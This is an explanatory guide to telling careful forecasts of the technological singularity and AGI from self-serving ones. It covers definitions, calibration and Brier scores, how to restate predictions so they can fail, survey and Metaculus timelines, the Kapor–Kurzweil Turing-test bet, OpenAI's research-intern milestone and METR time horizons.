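# How to Tell a Wise Prediction of the Technological Singularity from an Electioneering One

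## What a singularity prediction is and what makes one electioneering

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human affairs change beyond what people can foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is not well defined. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word for technological change in the 1950s. Since then, scientists, novelists, inventors and company heads have predicted a singularity, put dates on it, or denied that it will ever come. Many of them wanted something from their audience, such as money, votes, a law or readers.

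People often confuse the singularity, which concerns the pace of change, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level of ability at which AI matches people across most intellectual tasks. Forecasters define that level differently, so a forecast of AGI means little without its author's definition. The word "singularity" also has at least three meanings.

### Three versions of the singularity

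In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

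The argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible, but improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. To sustain it, each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, before the process dies out, whereas above 1 the process keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

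So AGI could arrive without Good's explosion following. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) separate the two, treating the explosion as a chain of events that may come after human-level AI. AI researchers now argue most about Good's version. University scientists and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that build such systems, were among those who wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose title puts the explosion in 2027. The term "intelligence explosion" still leaves open which kind is meant. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes one that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as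 well. New software takes as long as training a model, and new chip factories take much longer, so a date predicted for one kind of explosion does not apply to the others.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was concerned with the limits of foresight. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He held that greater-than-human intelligence would bring it about and that human equivalence alone would not be enough. That intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological enhancement, so his singularity could in principle happen without AGI. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

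The strong form of Vinge's idea is that nobody can predict anything about a world with minds smarter than ours. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it does. But a weak player can still predict, quite safely, that Deep Blue will win. Some questions about a world with superhuman minds may stay answerable in the same way, and Vinge himself went on to offer guesses about such a world, including human extinction.

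In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued that progress grows exponentially because technology helps to produce more technology, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years adds up over a century to about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate, and to 1,024 times the total of the century before. The premise is doubtful, however, because there is no agreed unit for measuring a year of progress.

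Kurzweil says explicitly that growth on this curve stays finite and only looks like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves. He also distinguishes AGI from the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 for the singularity, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Even if the first prediction proves right, the second, set sixteen years later, needs its own argument.

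Yudkowsky complained that people mix these versions together. The modest forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable after superhuman AI arrives and that superhuman AI does not speed up those trends. A speaker who promises Kurzweil's dates, Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's unpredictable future in one talk is making claims that cannot all be true.

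### Wise and electioneering forecasts

A wise forecast follows from stated evidence, is honest about its uncertainty and can be scored. In an electioneering forecast, the author's wish to win support, and not just the evidence, has shaped the content or the confidence. A candidate for office does the same when describing the next year with voters in mind.

Whether a prediction is wise or electioneering is a separate question from whether it comes true. Three in ten of the events to which a wise forecaster gives 70% should fail to happen, and a campaigner may be right because the truth happened to suit the campaign. Having an interest in a forecast's effect is not enough to make an author a campaigner, since almost everyone who publishes a forecast wants it to have some effect. History has examples of every combination of motive and accuracy, though outsiders can only infer whether a forecaster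 was sincere.

In 1965 Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. As far as anyone can tell, he was sincere and right. He worked for a chip maker and stood to gain if people believed him, but he drew the trend from counts that others could check. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of how to assess such forecasts, calls Moore's law a wildly successful prediction.

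The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, seem to have been sincere, but they were wrong. They proposed that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The proposal was a request for funding, so they too stood to gain from their prediction. Yet Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found little in it that seemed overly optimistic. The organisers had broken the problem into parts and knew several of the difficulties, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than they thought.

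Hubert Dreyfus campaigned against the claims of AI researchers and was largely right. In 1965 Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, wrote a paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI research to alchemy and ridiculed its claims. He also predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. Armstrong and colleagues judge him correct on both. They also quote Daniel Crevier, a historian of the field, who thought that researchers might have acted on some of the criticism much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

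Good is an example of someone who campaigned and made a wrong prediction. His paper opens with a plea: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." In a passage that Vinge quotes, he also called it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. We can't now establish whether the plea raised Good's own estimate of the probability. A reader can see that the plea and the prediction appear in the same paper, and often there is no other evidence.

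People campaign with denials and postponements as well. A company that hopes to avoid regulation has as much use for "not in our lifetimes" as a company raising money has for "within three years". Kurzweil tells of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who scorned the state of computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Kasparov's trade gave him a stake in the matter. (So did Kurzweil's book, which uses the story against sceptics, and contempt for the programs of 1992 is not quite a forecast about 1997.)

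A better case is *Superintelligence*, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio's reply to a newspaper article of January 2022. Bengio wrote that dated forecasts of superhuman AI had no scientific basis, and that readers should be warier of a forecast the more precise it seemed. He also argued that governments should regulate AI at once, because nobody knew how fast it would advance. His sceptical argument doesn't depend on that policy, so it is worth reading separately. He has since turned to work closer to Good's question, co-authoring the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues.

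Predicting a later date can also suit the forecaster. According to a common explanation that Armstrong and Sotala report, forecasters who place AI fifteen to twenty-five years away choose that date because it is near enough to make their work matter but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers.

### Probabilities, base rates and scores

"AGI will come by 2035" is either right or wrong, but a reader can't tell from it how sure the author is. "There is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035" includes the author's confidence, but no single outcome can refute it. Readers can instead check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

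A sensible starting point for a probability is the base rate, which is how often events of the given kind have happened in the past. If it snowed on three of the last thirty Christmas Days in a town, the base rate is 10%. For the singularity, it is hard to say which kind of event to count. No singularity has ever occurred, so counting only singularities gives a base rate of zero, but the same was true of every unprecedented event the day before it happened. The economist Robin Hanson instead places AI in a series of great transformations that includes farming and industry. Armstrong and colleagues object that those revolutions could easily have come at other times, so their spacing may follow no pattern. A third option is to count past predictions of human-level AI, and those whose dates have passed have a poor record. An author who quotes a base rate has already chosen among such classes,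 and that choice may largely determine the resulting probability.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, combines many forecasts into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose someone gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the event at 0.9 happens. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average is 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time, but three forecasts prove very little. If the event at 0.7 had also happened, the score would have been about 0.05.

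The squaring has a consequence that bears directly on electioneering. If a person's real belief is q and the stated probability is p, the score that this person should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. A speaker who privately thinks 60% and tells an audience 95% adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to the expected score on every such forecast. Exaggeration for effect therefore shows up in the score once enough forecasts have come due. But a prediction of a singularity in 2045 is a single forecast that won't be scored until then, while the speaker gets the applause now.

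### Why experts find this hard

The main finding of psychological research on expert judgment is that its quality depends more on the nature of the task than on other factors. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with a list of task conditions drawn from the work of the psychologist James Shanteau. The table below applies six of the ten conditions to a dated singularity forecast.

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when | A dated singularity forecast |
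|---|---|---|
| they get feedback, preferably at once | feedback is late or absent | none until the date passes |
| the task repeats | the task is unique | one event, if it happens at all |
| the problem splits into parts | it does not split | it can be split, but many forecasters do not try |
| objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is | trends are measurable; the step from trend to singularity is a judgement |
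| experts agree on what they are looking at | they disagree | they disagree even on the meaning of the word |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors | people expect errors |

Armstrong and Sotala counted only the last row as clearly favourable for dated AI forecasts. The most serious gap is the lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and adjusts. Someone who forecast in 2005 what machines would do in 2045 has had no such correction on the main question, though shorter-term questions about AI are now settled every year and give some practice.

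A forecaster can improve these conditions by splitting the singularity into steps, each with its own evidence, and by making interim predictions. Both move the task towards the left-hand column. Armstrong and Sotala add that where experts judge badly, a simple model built from the experts' own criteria often does better than the experts. A forecaster who publishes such a model gives readers something to test, which long experience alone does not. When two experienced forecasters disagree, a layman has no special skill in choosing between them.

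### Why the author comes last

The first step is therefore to restate the claim so that it could be proved wrong, and to check the evidence for it. Only after that is it time to look at the author, starting with what he or she stands to gain or lose, then profession and personality, and finally the record of earlier forecasts and whether success on short-range questions carries over to this one.

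The author comes late in the assessment because of the halo effect, the tendency to let one good or bad quality in a person influence how we judge the rest. A reader who starts with a forecaster's fame, or shares in an AI company, will find the argument stronger or weaker before reading it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that somebody else wrote the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the argument then seems stronger or weaker, the reader has been judging it by its author's name.

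A forecaster's reputation can mislead badly, as it did with Dartmouth and Dreyfus. The Dartmouth organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the designer of the IBM 701, IBM's first mass-produced computer. Dreyfus was an outsider with a grudge against the field's claims, yet his prediction proved more accurate. Armstrong and colleagues concede that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth forecast should have been the more reliable one, so a careful reading of the argument would not have guaranteed the right answer either. But a reader in 1955 could have questioned a weak assumption in the Dartmouth argument without knowing who had made it. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, and anyone who expected machines of that size to think was assuming that most of what the human brain does is unnecessary for thought.

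## Restating the prediction so that it can fail

A paper by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two estimates of the risk that AI will kill everyone. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%, with no time limit in the statement Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is easier to test because it can be compared with what has happened by September 2029, whereas no number of safe years would contradict Irving's.

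To restate a prediction, look for five things in it:

1. The event, described so that two people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it had happened.
2. The date by which it must happen.
3. The probability.
4. The conditions, meaning anything that has to be true before the prediction applies.
5. The judge, meaning the person or body that decides.

If one of these is missing, an evaluator can either leave the gap visible or fill it and mark the addition as their own. The next step is to write down what would count as failure before looking at the evidence. For a forecast with a probability, this is the outcome that would count against it, and the Brier score measures how much.

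The prediction's conditions need to be defined with the same care. If governments do regulate AI, Williams's claim no longer applies, so it can't be judged right or wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance how much regulation is enough, including whether a safety law in one American state would count. They also have to decide whether a voluntary agreement between companies would be a coordinated slowdown.

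Many singularity forecasts pack several claims into one sentence. "AGI will arrive by 2030 and set off an intelligence explosion that ends most jobs by 2035" contains three. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, an intelligence explosion has a 40% chance if it does, and the loss of most jobs by 2035 has a 50% chance if both happen. The chance that all three happen is then 10%. Someone who states them as one claim can also point later to whichever part came true. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* separates such claims. It gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and separately gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to.

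### Four types of prediction

Armstrong and Sotala count anything that constrains what we expect of the future as a prediction. They sort predictions about AI into four types, which fail in different ways.

A timeline fails when its date passes without the predicted event. For example, one prediction from 2011 was that within a decade AIs would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions. This hadn't happened by 2021, so the prediction failed.

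A scenario is a claim about what will follow if some condition holds. Robin Hanson's example is that human-level AI, if it is easy to copy and cheap to run, will cause mass unemployment. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is a scenario too. Neither can fail until somebody builds the machine, so a speaker who drops the "if" makes a much stronger claim.

A plan is a claim that a certain method will work, for example that people can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. Its supporters can always reply that nobody has tried hard enough, so the restatement should specify how much effort counts as a fair try.

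The last type, issues and metastatements, covers obstacles and claims about the whole field. One example is the physicist David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. The claim would fail if somebody built an AI without that understanding, but only if both sides had agreed beforehand on what counts as an AI and what counts as a new understanding.

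Some claims need very little restating. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 already has an event and a date. (A machine passes if judges who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person.) Readers have to go through the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's paper carefully to find out what would count as the "Omega point" he predicts for 2040.

Restating a claim can also show how little it rules out. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence is universal, meaning better than average in every possible circumstance. This still allows a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it does not prove that AI is impossible, although it sounds as if it does.

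Armstrong and Sotala warn against weakening or strengthening a claim while restating it. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer listed both among his stratagems for winning arguments, in which a debater stretches an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute and narrows his own until it is hard to refute. The restatement should be the most reasonable version that evidence could test, whether or not the reader likes the author.

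Their own example shows how hard this is. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that a formal system can express but cannot prove. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the claim that self-reference will cause problems in advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with. Their version is testable and, as they say, more likely to be true, but it is so much weaker that confirming it would barely support Lucas's conclusion. Keeping the original wording next to the restatement helps a reader see which of the two the evidence supports.

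### How definitions move the date

The event is usually the hardest part to pin down. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs two questions, and people could describe either one as its AGI forecast. On 26 October 2026, the median answer was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general AI system".

The weak version began under a grander name, as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must do four things:

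- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score 90% on a set of language questions that require everyday knowledge;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

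The question's author thought a typical college-educated person could do all of this easily. A mirror of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text.

Anyone who reports a change in forecasts also has to say which question they mean. In November 2025 the median was November 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the other question, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In just under a year, the first median moved by about two months and the second by more than two and a half years.

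The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who are selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The forecast is about whether more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the panel also judges the outcome.

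The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The institute's heading gives 2050 without the condition, which makes it sound like a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance is nearer to half of 80%, or 40%. The experts also put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, or 60% overall. On these figures, the chance of AGI reaches 50% at about 2057. These overall figures are approximate, since the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.

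The widest gap comes from the surveys that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest round, answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers put a 50% chance on reaching "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. They put the same chance on "full automation of labor", when machines could take over every occupation, by 2098.

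An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close together. The researchers do not know why they are 56 years apart, though they think differences in definition and wording may explain some of the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the dates from the 2023 round as 2047 and 2116. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved by five years between rounds, far less than it moves when the wording changes within a round. A speaker can cite the survey correctly while quoting 2042 to alarm an audience or 2098 to calm it.

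| What has to happen | When people answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four "weakly general" tests | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| One system passes the harder "general AI" tests | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
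| Machines could take over every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

The table mixes different groups of people, who also disagree for reasons other than wording. Even so, one pair of rows looks out of order, because the harder event has the earlier date. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, while the institute's AGI leaves out physical work and may cost five times as much as people. With a looser definition, the date can even be in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

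Even professional forecasters can misstate a result. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. Its report first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ. If every panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario, the average answer is 23%, but everyone is also certain that most of the panel will choose something else. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, discusses the mistake, and the institute has since corrected the wording.

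### A bet and a company milestone

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The prediction in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is a single sentence that leaves much undefined. "By 2029" could mean before that year begins or before it ends, and Turing never fixed the length of the test or the skill of the judges.

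The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) fill most of these gaps. Kurzweil and Kapor each join a three-person committee or name someone to serve in their place, and together they choose the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message for two hours each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. If no computer passes before the end of 2029, Kapor wins.

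The two men may change the rules only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. A session must have at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to decide.

These details matter because headlines often claim that a machine has passed the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of one test declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but he said that he had not won the bet (*Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet*, Business Insider, 2014). In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people that they were human. Whether such a result would win the bet depends on the bet's rules on two-hour interviews and ranking.

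The choice of judge matters too. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass on the bet's terms. A few months earlier, a play-money market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60%. That market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he won. The different forecasters and dates may explain some of the gap, but an AI passing the test is also a different event from the foundation announcing it. A commenter on another market, *AGI When?*, argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. If so, Kurzweil could lose under the bet's rules no matter how intelligent machines become.

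OpenAI also set a date for its "automated research intern", an AI assistant that does research at the level of an intern. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a deadline of September 2026 for the intern and March 2028 for a stronger AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

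This definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, so a system that completed one three-day task in twenty might satisfy it. OpenAI reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that an AI system had classified as successful. The company also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, that measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

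In the company's favour, it did not shorten the tasks at the last moment. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the goal in March as handling tasks that would take a person a few days, although the intern was "autonomous" then and the September definition puts it under human direction. OpenAI also published the unflattering figure on human help and called its measurements preliminary. But the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result, as Gear Live complained in *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026). OpenAI may well have met its goal, but outsiders had no agreed way to show that it had missed it, whereas Kapor has a rule under which he wins.

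A reader could still write down a clearer test for the March 2028 goal. For example, the system might have to complete 80% of a set of week-long research tasks without human help, with outside researchers choosing the tasks and grading the results.

### How a claim escapes failure

Some wordings make a forecast hard to refute. "AI could surpass us by 2030" is true even if the chance is one in a million, so nobody can refute it in 2031 by pointing out that nothing happened. "As early as 2028" rules out only the years before 2028, so the forecast isn't wrong if the event comes in 2060 or never. The remedy for both is to ask for the probability that the event will happen by the date mentioned.

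A hint is even harder to test. According to a Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr carried in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era. This can't be proved wrong, because an era has no agreed first day and "might" allows for the possibility that Astra doesn't mark the start.

Sceptics and alarmed speakers both leave out dates. In *Forecasts should specify the timeframe*, the writer Calum Chace quotes Elon Musk's warning that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and the AI researcher Andrew Ng's reply that killer robots might come "in the far future", neither of which gives a year. Chace argues that many such disputes are really about timing, and that people would disagree less if they stated the period they had in mind.

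The definition may also change after the forecast, so it helps to save the original wording with its date. Metaculus kept the same four tests but changed their label from "artificial general intelligence" to the more modest "weakly general AI". If a company stops using a term, its predictions about that term can also be forgotten without being withdrawn. When OpenAI published two pieces on the same day about recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI that helps to build better AI, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on *Research acceleration*, wrote that he thought RSI was "their new AGI".

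### A worked example

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote in 2016 that "superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon." The sentence includes an event but no date, probability, condition or judge to decide whether the prediction came true.

Chace notes that Etzioni relied on a survey in which most respondents put superintelligence at least 25 years away. Counting from 2016, that gives a date of 2041. The survey does not give a probability, because the share of respondents who choose an answer is not the chance that the answer is right. "Beyond the foreseeable horizon" sounds confident, so 90% seems a fair reading, but that number is the reader's estimate and Etzioni might reject it.

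The event needs something that people can observe. One option is to compare an AI system's work with that of leading specialists across a range of fields. Etzioni named no conditions. If a treaty halted AI research, his prediction could come true for a reason unrelated to his argument, so the restatement should exclude that case. It then reads:

> Unless governments halt advanced AI development, no AI system before the end of 2041 will outperform leading human specialists in at least eight of ten fields chosen in advance. Independent specialists will judge this by comparing the work without knowing who or what produced it. The probability of this prediction is 90%.

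The prediction fails if a system meets the standard by the deadline. Its Brier score would then be 0.81, compared with 0.01 if no system does.

An opponent might have restated Etzioni's sentence as "superintelligence will never come", which would be refuted if superintelligence arrived at any time, however late. That would be unfair, since according to Chace the sceptics he quotes do not deny that superintelligence is possible. A friend might have chosen "not within five years", which is now safely true. The restatement also shows a gap in the argument, since there could be reason to prepare for superintelligence now even if it is 25 years away.

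### When vagueness is honest

A careful researcher might object that nobody has settled what intelligence is, and that a forced definition can replace the interesting question with one that is merely easy to mark. The worry is reasonable, since a program could pass every listed test and still lack what people meant by "AGI". Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money market with very little trading, offers weak evidence for it. Traders gave a 76% chance that the market's author would not be comfortable using the term "AGI" for the system that eventually settles Metaculus's harder question.

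The objection justifies uncertainty about the concept. It does not justify leaving out numbers, because a forecaster can express that uncertainty too. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 70% in a loose sense and 20% in a strict one, and thinks each sense equally apt. The combined probability is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45.

The 45% is a fair summary, but nobody can score it until people agree on which sense applies. The forecaster should therefore also publish the 70% and the 20%, each with its definition.

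Uncertainty about the date calls for spreading the probability over many years. Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers later dates and never, partly because the author may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". This forecast does not depend on a precise date, which Bengio distrusted. It can still do badly, because readers can score each of the three figures as a separate prediction once its year has passed. Someone who says "anywhere from five to fifty years" without attaching probabilities also gives a wide range, but can claim success whenever AGI arrives within it.

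A forecaster can also avoid an unsettled concept by predicting events that do not depend on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, predicts when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey did the same for narrower tasks. Taken together, they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and to write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

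## Checking the evidence before looking at the author

Once a prediction is stated in a way that could be proved wrong, the reader can check the evidence for it, preferably without knowing who made it. One way is to copy out the argument without the author's name, employer and honours, and judge how probable the conclusion looks from what is left. Armstrong and Sotala recommend reading non-experts this way. They would allow an expert some leeway over a weak premise, because experts may know more than they manage to write down. But they also found that experts were no better than other people at predicting when AI would arrive, so it is safer to read everyone this way first and make any allowance for expertise afterwards.

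Reading without knowing the author works better for arguments than for measurements, because a measurement's value depends partly on who took it and how. A copy with the names removed should still describe who took the measurements, for example as "the company that sells the system".

### Kinds of support

Armstrong and Sotala sort the methods behind AI predictions into a few kinds. A causal model specifies what causes what, so a reader can change an input and see the answer change. A trend extrapolation extends a curve without explaining it, as Moore did with the number of components on a chip. A comparison with past cases treats AI as one of a class of similar events and predicts that it will behave as they did, as with Hanson's series of economic revolutions. A philosophical argument is an attempt to show from general premises that AI must, or cannot, do something. An appeal to authority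 relies on the reader's trust in the forecaster's judgement.

What a reader should question depends on the kind of support a prediction has. A reader can ask why a trend should continue, or why the author compared those cases and not others. A philosophical argument usually depends on one premise that opponents deny, so that is the premise to examine. An appeal to authority can't be assessed until the reader looks at the author.

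Many forecasts mix several kinds of evidence. In his 1999 "law of time and chaos", Kurzweil treats biological evolution, technology and computing as one process and builds a causal model on it to estimate when the singularity will happen. Moore's law is a key input. According to Armstrong and Sotala, the main evidence for the law of time and chaos is Kurzweil's own expertise, so a reader who sets aside who wrote it has much less reason to believe it.

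### Hard work or new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala also ask whether the predicted progress needs only sustained effort ("grind") or new ideas ("insight"). People forecast grind fairly well. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take, at least if they are not working on it themselves. Even the predicted release dates of video games, which take a lot of invention, are seldom wildly wrong. Moore's law is an extreme case, in which the work of many engineers averages out to a steady curve.

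It is much harder to predict when someone will have an insight. Mathematicians rarely predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been open since 1859, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. If AI needs a missing idea, predicting when it will arrive is harder still, because nobody knows what the idea is about.

Forecasts that rely on steady work do not automatically deserve more belief. Someone who says that AI will arrive when computers match the speed of the brain assumes that only speed is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often give no argument for this kind of assumption. The two researchers think that the plan to scan and simulate a human brain is one of the few backed by a convincing argument.

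For trends without a stated cause, they propose a counterfactual test. The reader imagines that history had gone a little differently in some respect that the model ignores, and asks whether the trend would have survived. Hanson's model treats the date of the industrial revolution as part of a pattern. A reader who believes that Protestantism was essential to that revolution, and that Protestantism was a fluke due to Martin Luther, cannot accept the model without giving up one of those beliefs. Hanson may still be right, but the test shows something else that his readers have to accept. Moore's law does better, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophes.

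### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters of a singularity now most often cite the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, not how long the model can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is measured.

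METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI model then attempts every task several times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. One can write it as

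p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

In METR's first published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, relayed on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the model had a 50% chance of success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of 25 minutes. Those two points put b at about 0.8. On that curve, doubling the length of a task lowers the chance of success from 50% to about 36%.

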